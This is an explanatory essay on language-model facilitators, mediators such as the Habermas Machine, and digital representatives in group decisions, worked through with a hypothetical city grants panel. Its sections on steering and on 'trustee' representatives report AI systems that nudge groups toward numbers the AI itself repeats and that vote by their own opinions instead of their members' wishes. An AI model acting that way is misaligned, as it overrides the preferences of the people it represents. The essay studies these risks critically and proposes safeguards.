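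The proposed mechanism is less well supported, since it comes from reading transcripts. It also doesn't fully explain why a charity's share fell consistently. Repeating unusual proposals should raise the share in some groups and lower it in others, unless the unusual proposals for that charity were mostly low. A direct test would randomly vary whether the facilitator repeats members' numbers.

### How to check for steering

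Steering can be detected by comparing how much each option received with the amounts in similar groups that had no facilitator. Satisfaction scores and measures of agreement can't reveal it. The charity groups liked having a facilitator and were just as united with one as without.

In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own facilitation rules by studying recorded discussions, then used them in 462 live conversations. The resulting facilitator posted 25 percent fewer messages than earlier ones that followed expert-written instructions, and participants reported less friction (1.42 instead of 1.60 on a five-point scale). Its 53 rules include staying silent during quick exchanges and asking one person one question instead of offering a numerical template that could anchor the group. It also records which rules it applied to each decision, so an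 auditor can look for patterns.

These are sensible precautions against steering, but every group in the research had one of two kinds of facilitator. With both kinds, participants moved towards the political motions they discussed by an average of 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Because no group talked without a facilitator, it is unclear whether the facilitators caused this shift or discussion alone would have.

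A single committee can't run a convincing comparison. Suppose the share that groups give to an option has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An experiment would then need about 117 groups with a facilitator and 117 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 5.5 points. A supplier with many customers could collect that much data, and a buyer should ask to see it, broken down by the kinds of option the groups chose between.

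The city panel can still take simpler precautions. Members can write down their own scores before the discussion, so that the chair can see afterwards which projects gained or lost the most. The chair can then reread the parts of the chat about those projects, looking for a number that one member suggested and the model then repeated. A large change in scores doesn't prove steering, since people are supposed to change their minds when they hear good arguments. The panel can also instruct the model to list every member's proposal together or not to repeat any numbers.

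### Speaking up for a minority

Some designers want the model to argue against the majority's view. A person who does this can lose standing with colleagues, and an appointed devil's advocate often sounds insincere. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system in which a member can privately send the model an objection, which the model rewords and posts as its own.

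An ordinary anonymous channel wouldn't protect the sender as well, because it reveals that somebody in the group disagrees, and in a group of four the others can often guess who. The proposed model therefore also posts objections it generates itself, so that nobody can tell whether any particular objection came from a person.

The idea backfired when Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". They told the seniors to favour a safe option and the junior to favour a bold one. To make disagreement feel risky, they said that the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus, although everyone was paid the same in the end.

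Each group made one decision without a model and one with it. In half the groups, the model posted its own counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, it also passed on the junior's private messages, and the seniors didn't know it could do this. The table gives the juniors' average ratings on a seven-point scale and how much they typed.

| Juniors' experience | No model | Model's own counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
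|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The counterarguments helped because the junior was no longer the only one disagreeing. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, links the improvement to a more open atmosphere in which juniors felt less isolated. When the model relayed the juniors' own arguments, the juniors watched the seniors dismiss them. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Juniors also had to wait for the model's next turn, and by then the conversation might have moved on.

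Only 12 juniors tried each version, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller test, with 48 people, that gives some support for the benefit of open counterarguments. But the final decisions in the larger experiment matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. The juniors who liked the counterarguments had a better discussion, but there was no clear sign that they had more influence on the result. Similarly, members of the charity groups praised the facilitators for including everyone, although participation stayed as uneven as before.

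The relay also misleads the other members about who is speaking. On the city panel, a relayed objection to one project might come from a member with ties to a rival applicant, and the chair would have no way to ask about those ties. Lee, Kim and colleagues warned that amplifying a minority's opinions without checking them could introduce new bias. A model that openly posts its own counterarguments avoids this problem. The same technique can be used to challenge another model's advice instead of the majority's view.

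### Preparing members before they meet

A model can also work with each member before the meeting and take no part in the discussion itself. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* with 391 groups of three people. The groups discussed contested US policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them what they thought, what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

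Groups whose members had used the chatbot then had better discussions, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with the video and 0.27 compared with writing alone. Discussions scored higher when people gave reasons, respected counterarguments and looked for common ground. The benefit was clearest in groups that contained people on both sides. The same language model that ran the chatbot did the scoring, although the researchers checked a sample of 108 messages by hand. They measured the quality of the discussions but not of any decisions, so a committee can't assume that its choices would also improve.

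The model doesn't relay members' remarks during the meeting, so it can't anchor the group on one member's number there. But participants who had prepared with the chatbot shifted their opinions during that private session, whereas the others shifted theirs during the group discussion. If the chatbot steers a member's opinion, the other members can't see it happen or object. A panel that prepares its members this way should record their opinions before and after the session, and compare the changes with those of members who prepared on paper.

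## Having a model write the common position

A mediator also takes in each member's views separately, but it returns a single text for the whole group to adopt. For the city panel, that might be a one-page statement of funding priorities. Whoever drafts the page decides which opinions to merge and which to leave out. When a model drafts it, the members usually see only the finished text.

### The Habermas Machine, step by step

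The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that political decisions gain legitimacy from free public argument. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. The experiments ran in April and May 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026).

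Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes and went through these steps:

1. Each member states how far they agree with a position and privately writes three to ten sentences explaining why.
2. A language model, called the generative model, reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A second model, called the reward model, reads one member's opinion next to one candidate and scores how highly that member would rank it. Repeating this for every member and every candidate gives a predicted ranking for each person.
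4. A program counts the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and picks a winner. This is the simulated election.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four winning statements. The members then rank these four themselves.
6. Each member writes a critique of the statement that came top. The generative model uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members rank those too.
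7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one, and state again where they stand on the question.

The details of the drafting come from *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong. Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the sizes of the majorities decide the winner. One reason for choosing this method is that a model produces many near-identical drafts, which would split the vote if only first choices counted and could let a less popular statement win.

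Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The generative model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the reward model has 1.4 billion. DeepMind trained the reward model on earlier participants' rankings and the generative model on statements those participants had rated highly. The researchers also tried Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model from 2024, with instructions but no extra training. It predicted people's rankings less accurately than the small reward model did.

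Gemini 1.5 Pro is long out of date, so this comparison is a poor guide to what current models can do. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report a more useful result from a test in which researchers removed parts of the system. In that test, the simulated election did the most to win members' support for the statements. A committee that pastes its members' opinions into a chatbot and asks for a summary therefore leaves out this step.

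### What the experiments found

The comparison with human mediators involved 439 of the participants, according to Huxley's *Habermas's Machine*. AI News describes groups of six in which one participant, serving as mediator, wrote a statement for the group and the machine wrote another. Participants preferred the machine's statement in 56 percent of cases. That lead is modest, and the human mediators were themselves participants, so a committee with a skilled chair or an experienced clerk can't assume that the machine would do better. The machine took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

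Groups were less divided after using the machine. People who read each other's opinions without a mediator did not move closer together. But human mediators increased agreement by about as much as the machine did, according to the LessWrong explainer. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having a shared draft to react to, whoever writes it. The shifts were small. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) summarises a public talk in which Tessler said that views on deeply entrenched issues hardly changed.

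The researchers then repeated the exercise with a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 members chosen to reflect the UK's demographics and got similar results, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*.

A mediator can add substantive ideas of its own to a group's statement. In one session, five people considered whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement mainly opposed compulsion and proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which none of the five had suggested. Presenting the model's proposal as part of the group's common position could steer the members, although they were free to reject it and a good human mediator might do the same. Four of the five ended up opposing fines for people who don't vote. The fifth still disagreed and had stopped contributing by the critique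 round.

### How one wrong prediction can change the winner

Suppose the city panel's model drafts three statements. Statement A puts youth and arts projects first, C puts food and repairs first, and B reserves half the fund for each. Two members rank them A, B, C. Two rank them C, B, A. The fifth ranks them B, C, A.

Only one member ranks B first, while two rank A first and two rank C first. But three of the five members prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so B wins under the Schulze method.

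Now suppose the reward model swaps the fifth member's top two choices, predicting C, B, A, and gets everything else right. C now beats B by 3 to 2 and still beats A, so C wins.

If the system shows the panel only the winning statement, nobody can see that three of the five members would have preferred a different draft. The two who ranked C first are pleased, the two who wanted A assume the others outvoted them, and the fifth finds C acceptable.

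In DeepMind's experiments, members ranked four statements themselves, which would correct this error if B was one of the four. But if the reward model selected each of those four from 16 drafts, its predictions eliminated 60 of the 64 drafts before members saw any.

Even with perfect predictions, the winner depends on the aggregation rule. The table applies four common rules to the same five rankings.

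| Rule | Winner with the true rankings | Winner if the model mispredicts the fifth member |
|---|---|---|
| Most first places | A and C tie with 2 each | C, with 3 |
| Drop the statement with the fewest first places, then recount | C, by 3 to 2 | C, by 3 to 2 |
| Head-to-head comparisons (Schulze) | B | C |
| Two points for a first place, one for a second | B, with 6 points to C's 5 | C, with 6 points to B's 5 |

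All four rules are respectable, and countries and clubs use versions of most of them. None accounts for how strongly people feel, so a member who detests C has the same influence as one who slightly prefers B. An earlier DeepMind system, from 2022, added up predicted levels of agreement, but this assumes that one person's "strongly agree" means the same as another's, and it may encourage members to exaggerate.

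Wrong predictions of members' preferences are more likely to change the result of a simulated vote when the group is closely divided, which is also when it most needs a mediator. Suppose a reward model correctly predicts which of two statements a member prefers 80 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. In a group of five split 3 to 2, the simulated vote picks the wrong statement about 35 percent of the time. This falls to 15 percent with a 4 to 1 split and 6 percent when the group is unanimous.

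In a large group, random errors mostly cancel out, but errors that fall on one kind of person don't. If 1,000 residents prefer B to C by 550 to 450, and the model misreads 51 of B's supporters because they write in a second language, C wins by 501 to 499. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this risk and cite evidence that language models predict preferences less accurately for people who don't write in standard English. They trained the machine on a sample of 2,110 people in which over-65s were underrepresented. A panel with older members or members who write very little should ask a supplier how accurately its model predicts the preferences of people like them.

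### When a group's majorities contradict each other

A mediator usually has to summarise reasons as well as preferences. Even if the model reads every opinion correctly, this creates a problem that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call the discursive dilemma.

Suppose three members of the panel are deciding whether to fund the community kitchen. They agree to fund it only if it meets a real need and the applicant can deliver it.

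| | Is the need real? | Can the applicant deliver? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views contradict each other even though each member's views are consistent. Most members think the need is real, most think the applicant can deliver, and most oppose the grant that follows from those two judgements. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. Any procedure that accepts every consistent set of opinions, treats all members alike and decides each proposition by the same rule, using only members' views on that proposition, will sometimes produce contradictions or fail to reach a judgement.

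Any summary of "the group's view" therefore depends on how the model resolves this conflict. A model that first lists what the members agree on will find two points in favour of the kitchen and may recommend funding it. If it counts the recommendations first, it will report that the panel is against funding it, and will then have to explain a rejection for which no single reason has majority support. A single line in the supplier's prompt might determine the order.

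To avoid leaving this choice to the model, the panel can decide before discussing any project whether to vote on the criteria and accept the decision they imply, or to vote directly on the grant. It can also require the model to report all three counts. The chair would then see the contradiction and could ask Members 2 and 3 to discuss their different reasons, which might change someone's mind.

### Whether minority views survive

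A summary can also lose an opinion altogether. Tessler and colleagues checked for this using embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They found the direction in which "yes" answers to a question differ from "no" answers, then measured where each group statement fell between the majority's opinions and the minority's. The first statements gave each side weight roughly in proportion to its share of the group. The statements revised after the critiques gave the minority more weight than its share. One plausible reason is that people who dislike a draft have more to write about it.

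The machine didn't simply side with the majority, which is reassuring. But a statement can fall midway between "yes" and "no" by being vague, and the test can't show whether the minority's reasons are in the text. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people who judged the statements found the machine's clearer than the human mediators' and better at presenting the majority position. The two did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority position.

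People can also disagree about what counts as fair. On a panel split 4 to 1, the dissenter's view could get a fifth of the text, a full paragraph or a separate statement. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026), which is about how AI systems portray social groups, points out that someone has to decide whether to average differing positions, weight them or keep them apart. Each choice presents a different picture of the group.

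The risk may grow with scale. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could work in 100 groups of ten. The machine would then merge the groups' statements in clusters of ten, and merge the results. People could inspect the text at each level, which makes the process easier to check than one large summary. But suppose 100 residents, one in each group, share a concern about wheelchair access. If each group's statement omits the concern because only one member holds it, a view held by a tenth of the residents will be missing from the text used in every later merge.

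A draft can also reduce a minority view to general language. In a hypothetical example from *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), 12 of 200 participants in a transport discussion ask for wheelchair-accessible vehicles, and the draft promises "inclusive design". This phrase doesn't commit anyone to buying accessible vehicles, though a quick reader might think it covers the request.

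### Statements that everyone can sign

A system designed to find broad support tends towards vague language, because a statement that names a sum, a deadline or a responsible body gives some members a reason to reject it. All five members of the city panel could endorse "We value both young people and basic services" and still not know whether to fund the orchestra or the kitchen.

In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on a public platform where agents write and rank statements for their users. They compared ten ways of producing a common statement across ten discussions. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the participants and how easily a policymaker could act on it.

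| Method | Preferred to a plain one-prompt summary (judge 1 / judge 2) | Ease of acting on it, out of 5 (judge 1 / judge 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements, Schulze method picks the winner | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One prompt that asks for a specific statement | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

The platform's own method produced the most representative statements but gave policymakers little to act on. Asking for specifics made the statements easier to act on but less representative. How much support they lost is uncertain, because the two judges disagreed widely. One estimated that participants would mostly have preferred a plain summary, while the other estimated that they would have liked the specific statements almost as much as the platform's own. No people took part in the judging, so a committee that wants to know whether its members recognise themselves in a draft should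 ask them.

The city panel could reduce vagueness by asking the mediator for a statement of what share of the fund should go to each kind of project, instead of a statement of "our priorities". If the members can't agree on such a statement, they will at least have found out what they disagree about.

### The critics and the designers' replies

Tessler and colleagues first presented their 2026 paper at a Knight First Amendment Institute workshop in April 2025, before some of the main criticisms appeared, but it answers several of the concerns those criticisms raise.

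The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg worry that people trust the machine because they think it is objective. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they argue that this trust may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method. Pearce's *What if everybody argued at the same time?* quotes their point that different voting procedures can turn the same inputs into very different collective choices, and that changing the model's parameters would also change which statement wins. The table above illustrates the effect of voting procedures. Participants in the DeepMind study rated the machine's statements as less biased than the human ones, but few people could judge from a finished statement whether it had been selected fairly.

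The designers answer that an explicit voting rule makes the system easier to inspect than an ordinary chatbot. A group can see the rule and replace it, for example with one that gives a minority more weight. They also propose letting members see and correct their predicted rankings, and having the system ask a question when it is unsure what someone thinks. These are good answers to the objection, but they describe features a future system could have. Members couldn't correct the predictions in the version the designers tested.

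Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to the machine's goal of producing agreement, because a discussion that ends by showing that two positions are irreconcilable then counts as a failure. For Habermas, people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement but needn't reach it, and any result must stay open to challenge. Members of the DeepMind groups privately wrote two short texts and ranked two sets of statements, but they had no way to dispute the procedure itself.

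Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can include a clear account of what divides people, in the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". They add that the machine's statements are proposals for people to amend or reject. A committee can instruct its mediator to report disagreement in this form. But the training described above rewarded statements that people ranked highly and rated as good, so a buyer should test whether a mediator will report a deadlock, for example by giving it two directly opposed opinions and seeing whether it invents a compromise.

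In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra raises a different problem, which is that the members of a group never meet or talk to each other. Sætra argues that much of the benefit comes from friction between people, because it shows them what others care about and why. The study measured agreement and support for the statements, but not whether members came to trust or respect each other more.

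Tessler, one of the method's designers, called it "minimally deliberative" at the public talk, and the 2026 paper accepts that trust and empathy may suffer. The paper also gives reasons for keeping people apart. They may write more honestly when nobody is watching, and an online process can include people who would never be included in an in-person meeting. In surveys, participants often reported learning about other views and almost never reported unwanted pressure to change their own.

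The lost contact matters more for some groups than for others. A thousand residents who will never meet again lose little, since the realistic alternative is a questionnaire. The five panel members lose more, because they have to work together all year and defend their grants in public. They could have the model draft a statement from their written views, then meet to argue about it.

### Making the draft open to challenge

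The simplest remedy is to publish the aggregation rule before anyone writes an opinion, because once members know which statement each rule would select, any choice of rule favours somebody. The notice should also state how many drafts the model writes, how many of them members will see and how it handles majorities that contradict each other.

Members can then check how the system has represented them. In the worked case, the fifth member would only need to see the line "predicted ranking: C, B, A" to correct it. Zaghouani proposes a similar check for the text. For each clause, a program lists the contributions most similar to it. The program then removes a contribution and has the model write the statement again. If the clause disappears, the contribution probably influenced it. Members could use this record to ask where a sentence came from or what happened to their own point.

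Anyone who finds a misrepresentation could challenge up to three clauses a round, with a higher limit for people whose views are rare in the group. The system would offer two or three alternative wordings and pass unresolved disputes to a human facilitator. Zaghouani estimates that processing 500 people's contributions would cost about $8 in model fees and take half an hour of a facilitator's time. Nobody has yet tested the proposal with real groups. It would also reduce privacy, because on a panel of five, a record of who influenced which sentence would show the chair exactly who objected to what.

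*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) says that a right to challenge is real only if people know they can use it and how, get a prompt and impartial second look, and receive an explanation and a remedy. In Zaghouani's transport example, the system offers new wording and the participant picks one version, which settles the matter without a facilitator. This is quick but not impartial, because the model that wrote the faulty clause also wrote the alternatives. For a small panel, the chair or another member could review the challenge instead.

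Few people may use such a right unless the process requires a response. On the Habermolt platform, users can edit anything an agent writes for them, and a weekly email invites them to review one item. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the figure doesn't distinguish them from people who never looked. The city panel could require each member to answer two questions before the vote: "Is your main reason in this text?" and "Does it commit you to anything you oppose?"

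The last safeguard is a real vote on the final text. Members of a five-person panel can read and rank four half-page drafts in a few minutes, so they don't need a model to predict their choice. A simulated election is useful for cutting dozens of drafts to a shortlist, and the panel can keep the discarded drafts on file in case somebody thinks a better option is missing. The ballot should include "none of these", and anyone who votes against the winning text should be able to attach a paragraph in their own words.

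## Letting a model speak or vote for a member

A vote on the final text works only if every member can cast one. If a member of the city panel is ill on the day, a digital representative could speak or vote in their place. When it votes, its prediction of the member's choice counts as the member's vote. A mediator may also predict how members would rank its drafts, but the members can still vote on the winner.

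### How to build one

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods for predicting how a member would vote on something new. Prompting gives a general model a description of the member, such as past votes and survey answers. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of people's choices. This can make its predictions more accurate, but a model trained only on votes about environmental and social issues may do badly on anything else. The paper also recommends asking members open questions, because their reasons help a model predict their views on unfamiliar proposals.

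Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested whether fine-tuned models could predict people's policy choices, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In an online experiment, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the volunteers, describing each volunteer by characteristics such as age, education and political leaning. The models correctly predicted about 70 to 77 percent of the other half's choices, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. They mostly did better than a rule that assumed people always prefer their own side's proposals.

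The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better. But a representative given only a member's age, education and politics can only predict the member's views from those of similar people. A panel should give the representative the member's own scores and comments on earlier applications.

### When a replacement is good enough

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose judging a model that represents a member by the group's outcome. With the model in the member's place, the group's procedure should produce results that are worth as much to each member, on average, as the results with the person present. The model can meet this standard without reproducing everything the member would write.

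Predicting each of the person's answers is a different goal. It can be too strict, because two differently worded comments may have the same effect on the decision. It can also be too lax, because errors can build up over several rounds. For example, one wrong comment may change the mediator's draft, and everyone then responds to a different text.

Jarrett and colleagues tested language models as representatives of group members, using records of 1,662 discussions from the Habermas Machine research. The models replaced people only at the critique step, where members comment on the first draft. The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, and tested them on 462 people and a set of questions that the training data didn't include. Predicted agreement with the revised statement fell little or not at all when the fine-tuned models replaced one member or the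 whole group. It fell significantly when the replacements were models without fine-tuning.

One participant supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger fine-tuned model included that worry in its critique, while the smaller one endorsed the draft. Another model estimated how much participants would agree with each statement, so no participant confirmed that a representative had represented their views. Jarrett and colleagues built the representatives to simulate and improve procedures, and don't advocate using them in place of accountable people.

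A poor representative can pass the outcome test if the procedure would have ignored the member anyway. When the researchers replaced only one member, a model acting as judge detected little difference between the statements that good and poor representatives led to, probably because the mediator tended to ignore unusual critiques. A panel should therefore test its representatives on decisions that one vote could have changed.

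### Voting as the member would, or in the member's interest

Political theorists distinguish two kinds of representative. A delegate votes as the person they represent would, while a trustee votes for whatever seems best for that person, even if the person would disagree. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, telling voters that a representative owed them judgement as well as hard work.

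Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two using 100 invented American voters and four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For the delegate, a model predicted each voter's choice. For one version of the trustee, it scored how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for the voter, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers then added up the scores for each option:

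U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later periods count. The trustee voted for the option with the higher total. A second version weighed one short-term score against one long-term score.

The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without giving it a voter's profile. The table shows how often the votes matched that view on contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage.

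| Voters | Delegate | Trustee that gives most weight to the long term |
|---|---|---|
| All, with Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| All, with GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| Republicans, average of the models | 19% | 62% |
| Democrats, average of the models | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000, average of the models | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000, average of the models | 73% | 78% |

Telling a model to weigh long-term interests thus moved votes towards the model's own opinions, and moved Republicans' votes the most. On a real panel, this would steer members' votes away from what they want. For example, the model might vote for orchestras on behalf of a member who wants kitchens, because it rates the long-term benefits of music highly.

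On policies where experts largely agree, the trustees' votes generally moved towards the expert consensus. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent. But the models' own views matched that consensus on all these policies, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees reasoned better about voters' interests or just followed the models' opinions again. The voters were also invented, so nobody could check whether a vote had served them.

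A panel should therefore use a delegate for questions of preference and put that in its instructions. Even an accurate delegate votes on the views the member held before the meeting, and the member might have changed their mind after hearing the others. Fulay, Demir and colleagues regard it as an open question whether models can simulate the result of a real discussion.

### What members tell their representatives

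A delegate also depends on what the member chooses to reveal. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* analyses this as a game between two members. The model starts with an assumption about what people generally want, and each representative's expected position is

λ × the member's preference + (1 − λ) × the model's assumption

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the member reveals more. The group's decision is the average of the two positions. Each member wants a decision close to their own preference, but revealing information takes effort. In the game, revealing everything is infinitely costly, so nobody does it.

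Suppose the model's default estimate is that people want 50 percent of the city's fund to go to youth projects, but both members want 80 percent. In the simple case from the paper's simulations, λ equals the share of information revealed, and the cost of revealing it is −ln(1 − λ). Each member stops where the benefit of revealing a little more equals its cost. With distances measured in tens of percentage points, this means 9(1 − λ) = 1/(1 − λ), so λ = 2/3. The decision is 70 percent, although both members wanted 80, because each left some of the explaining to the other.

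If one member wants 80 percent and the other 20, each has to counter the other's influence. The condition becomes 9 = 1/(1 − λ), so both reveal eight-ninths, and the decision is 50 percent, the average of what they want. Members who agree can therefore get a worse result than members who disagree. The panel can reduce this problem by making it quick to brief a representative, for example by requiring everyone to complete a short form.

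The game covers members who withhold information, but members could also lie. A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. According to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), conventional methods for training models on people's preferences aren't strategyproof. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) argues against averaging when people have a stake in the result and can misrepresent their preferences.

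Suppose the five members want to give youth projects 20, 30, 40, 50 and 80 percent of the fund. The average is 44. If the member who wants 80 tells their representative "100", the average rises to 48, closer to that member's goal. The median, the middle number, stays at 40. For a choice along a single scale, taking the median removes the incentive to exaggerate, provided each member prefers results closer to their own number.

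### Shareholders and citizens

Fulay, Demir and colleagues propose digital representatives for people who own shares through mutual funds. Fund managers normally vote those shares, knowing little about what the investors want. Some managers now let investors choose a voting policy, but only 2 percent of those eligible joined a pilot at Vanguard, a large US fund manager. Vanguard (2026) reports that participation has since grown more than sixfold, to over half a million investors. These investors still choose a general policy instead of deciding each vote.

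Fund managers may soon cast fewer votes themselves. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports new guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that lets managers of index funds stop voting, abstain or hand the decision to investors.

Under the proposal, a model would estimate the probability that each investor supports a motion, and the fund would weight the estimates by the size of each investment. The fund could first round each estimate to a yes or no, which can change the result. If three investors have equal stakes and the estimates are 55, 55 and 10 percent, the motion wins by two votes to one with rounding, but loses without it because average support is 40 percent. Fulay, Demir and colleagues haven't tested the system, but suggest checking its predictions against investors' real votes.

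In augmented democracy, each citizen would have a software agent, or "digital twin", that could express their preferences on individual policies, so they wouldn't have to accept a party's whole programme. Gudiño-Rosero judges that language models aren't ready for this. They may be more useful for estimating what a population wants. In the Brazilian data, the choices of 5 percent of the participants explained about 30 percent of the variation in how popular the proposals were with everyone. Adding a model's predictions for more participants raised this to about 75 percent.

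The voting rule also affects how much harm poor predictions do. *Generative AI voting* (2024) simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections, with models standing in for people who abstain. Proportional rules such as equal shares, which gives every voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support, produced fairer results and fairer representation. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) warns that majority voting can be much more vulnerable to inaccurate representatives.

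### Good averages and badly represented groups

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two models use Americans' demographic details, ideology and interest in politics to predict how they voted in three presidential elections. For 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 85 percent of individual votes correctly and came within about 3 percentage points of the overall Democratic share. But it underestimated that share by 10.6 points among men and overestimated it by 3.5 points among women, and these errors partly cancelled out in the total. It also overestimated the Democratic share among Native American voters by 13.5 points, though this figure comes from only 89 people.

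Running the model five times and taking the majority answer didn't help, because the model gave the same answer every time for more than 99 percent of voters. Telling the model not to underrepresent the views of a voter's racial or ethnic community roughly doubled the largest error for any racial group, from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

Changing the information in the profile had more effect. Leaving out gender cut the largest gender-group error by 42 percent, but leaving out race raised the average error across racial groups by 42 percent. Neither change significantly reduced accuracy. A supplier therefore has to test the effect of including each piece of information instead of assuming that more detail, or less, is fairer. In the Brazilian experiment, the models were also less accurate for conservatives and people without a college education.

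### How a 90 percent match can flip decisions

Suppose the city panel decides its 200 applications by simple majority. With every member present, it would split 3–2 on 40 of them and 4–1 on 60, and would be unanimous on the other 100. Assume that a representative votes as its member would 90 percent of the time, that it is equally likely to err on every application, and that different representatives err independently.

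If one member is absent, the representative's vote matters only when the other four are tied. This happens when the absent member would have been in the majority of a 3–2 split. If the absent member is as likely as anyone else to be in the majority, the other four tie in three-fifths of the 40 close cases, or 24. The representative gets a tenth of these wrong, so about 2.4 decisions flip.

If all five members send representatives, the true majority in a 3–2 split still wins in three situations:

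- All three of its votes are right (0.9³ = 0.729).
- Two are right, and at least one of the minority's two votes is wrong (0.243 × 0.19 = 0.046).
- One is right, and both of the minority's votes are wrong (less than 0.001).

The total is 0.775, so 22 percent of the close decisions flip, or about 9 of the 40. The same method gives 4.7 percent for 4–1 splits and 0.9 percent for unanimous decisions, which together add almost 4 more flipped decisions.

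Errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly, because the applications that divide the panel are probably also the hardest to predict. A representative that is right on 60 percent of the 40 close cases and 97.5 percent of the rest is still right on 90 percent overall.

| Where the errors fall | Decisions flipped with one representative | Decisions flipped with five |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all 200 applications | 2.4 | 12.7 |
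| Mostly on the 40 close ones | 9.6 | 18.7 |

If the absent member's seat stayed empty, the panel would have 24 ties. Tossing a coin for each would give the wrong result about 12 times. A representative that is right on 60 percent of close cases would do only slightly better. The panel could avoid all these errors by sending the absent member the 24 tied applications and waiting for an answer.

### Checks before a vote counts

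Fulay, Demir and colleagues want shareholders to receive each vote with the reasons for it, so that they can correct their representative for future votes. On a grants panel, a correction after the vote may be too late because the city may already have committed the money, so each member should approve their representative's votes before they count. Since few Habermolt users revised what their agents had submitted, the panel shouldn't treat silence as approval. It could record an unconfirmed vote as an abstention. Members should also be able to withdraw their representative at any time, and to cancel its votes until the panel announces the result.

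Each member needs their own accuracy check, because the model can represent one member badly even when its average accuracy across members is high. The member could vote on 30 past applications that the model hasn't used, then compare their votes with the model's. Even 27 matches out of 30 would be consistent with a true agreement rate from about 73 to 98 percent, so the panel should keep adding to the sample. It should also include plenty of close cases.

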